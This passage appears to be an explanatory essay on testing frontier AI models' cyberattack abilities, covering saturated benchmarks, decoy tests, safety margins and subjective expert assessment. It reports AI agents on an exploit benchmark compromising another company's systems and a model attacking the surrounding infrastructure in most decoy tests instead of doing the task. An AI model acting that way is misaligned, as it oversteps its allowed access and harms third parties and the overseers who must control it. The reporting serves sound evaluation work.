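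Hard tests also become less useful as models improve. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a capture-the-flag exercise between August and November 2025. For Astra, OpenAI retired both the capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench, which it had used to assess the High level, because they were too easy for the newest models.

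Tests of exploit ability can also be dangerous to run. OpenAI says that agents working on the ExploitGym benchmark compromised another company's systems, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI later built decoy tests from the benchmark's hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. A private fork keeps simulated thefts off the public blockchain, but it doesn't by itself stop an agent from attacking the computer that runs the fork.

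Testing agents on recent incidents makes memorised answers less of a problem. After Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI built a second version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. DeFi regularly supplies new cases, with records of how much the thief earned. But each set stays new only until developers train the next models, and a few months of thefts yield few hard cases. Peng and colleagues found 22 suitable incidents of all kinds. Every incident also involves a flaw that somebody has already exploited, so even a new one may follow an old pattern.

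A safety margin means setting the warning threshold well below the capability level that matters. In CyberChainBench, the margin would have had to be wide, because the hard score jumped from zero to 30.7% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A developer that waited for the first success on hard cases would have had no warning. GPT-5.2 would have reached a threshold of 24% on easy exploits, one step earlier, but the developer would then have had to treat a model with no measured success on complex attacks as if it were dangerous.

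Some of that burden falls on defenders. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to create more friction than it wants at first and to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security. The size of a margin is also partly guesswork. Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer from its policy in 2024 because evaluation science could not support confident predictions about how large a buffer should be. Google keeps a buffer but can move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the actual capability threshold. This avoids needless restrictions when the alert threshold was set too low, but it also lets the company respond to a warning by moving the threshold.

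Expert judgement can catch what fixed tests miss. An expert can notice that an agent understood a flaw but gave up over a bad profit estimate, or that it passed a test without triggering the intended bug. Experts can also recognise when a simple bug puts a lot of money at risk. But their time is scarce, and they may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Google acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis". In February 2026 Anthropic said that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Cyber assessments face the same problem, because as models improve, fewer tests produce a clear failure and conclusions depend more on how people interpret the results.

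The experts may also work for the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI used Irregular as well as its own staff, which helps. But it withheld the names of the products Astra broke into and the details of the attacks because some of the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders can't repeat the tests that mattered most. They could repeat a test built from recent DeFi thefts, since the contracts, transactions and losses are already public.
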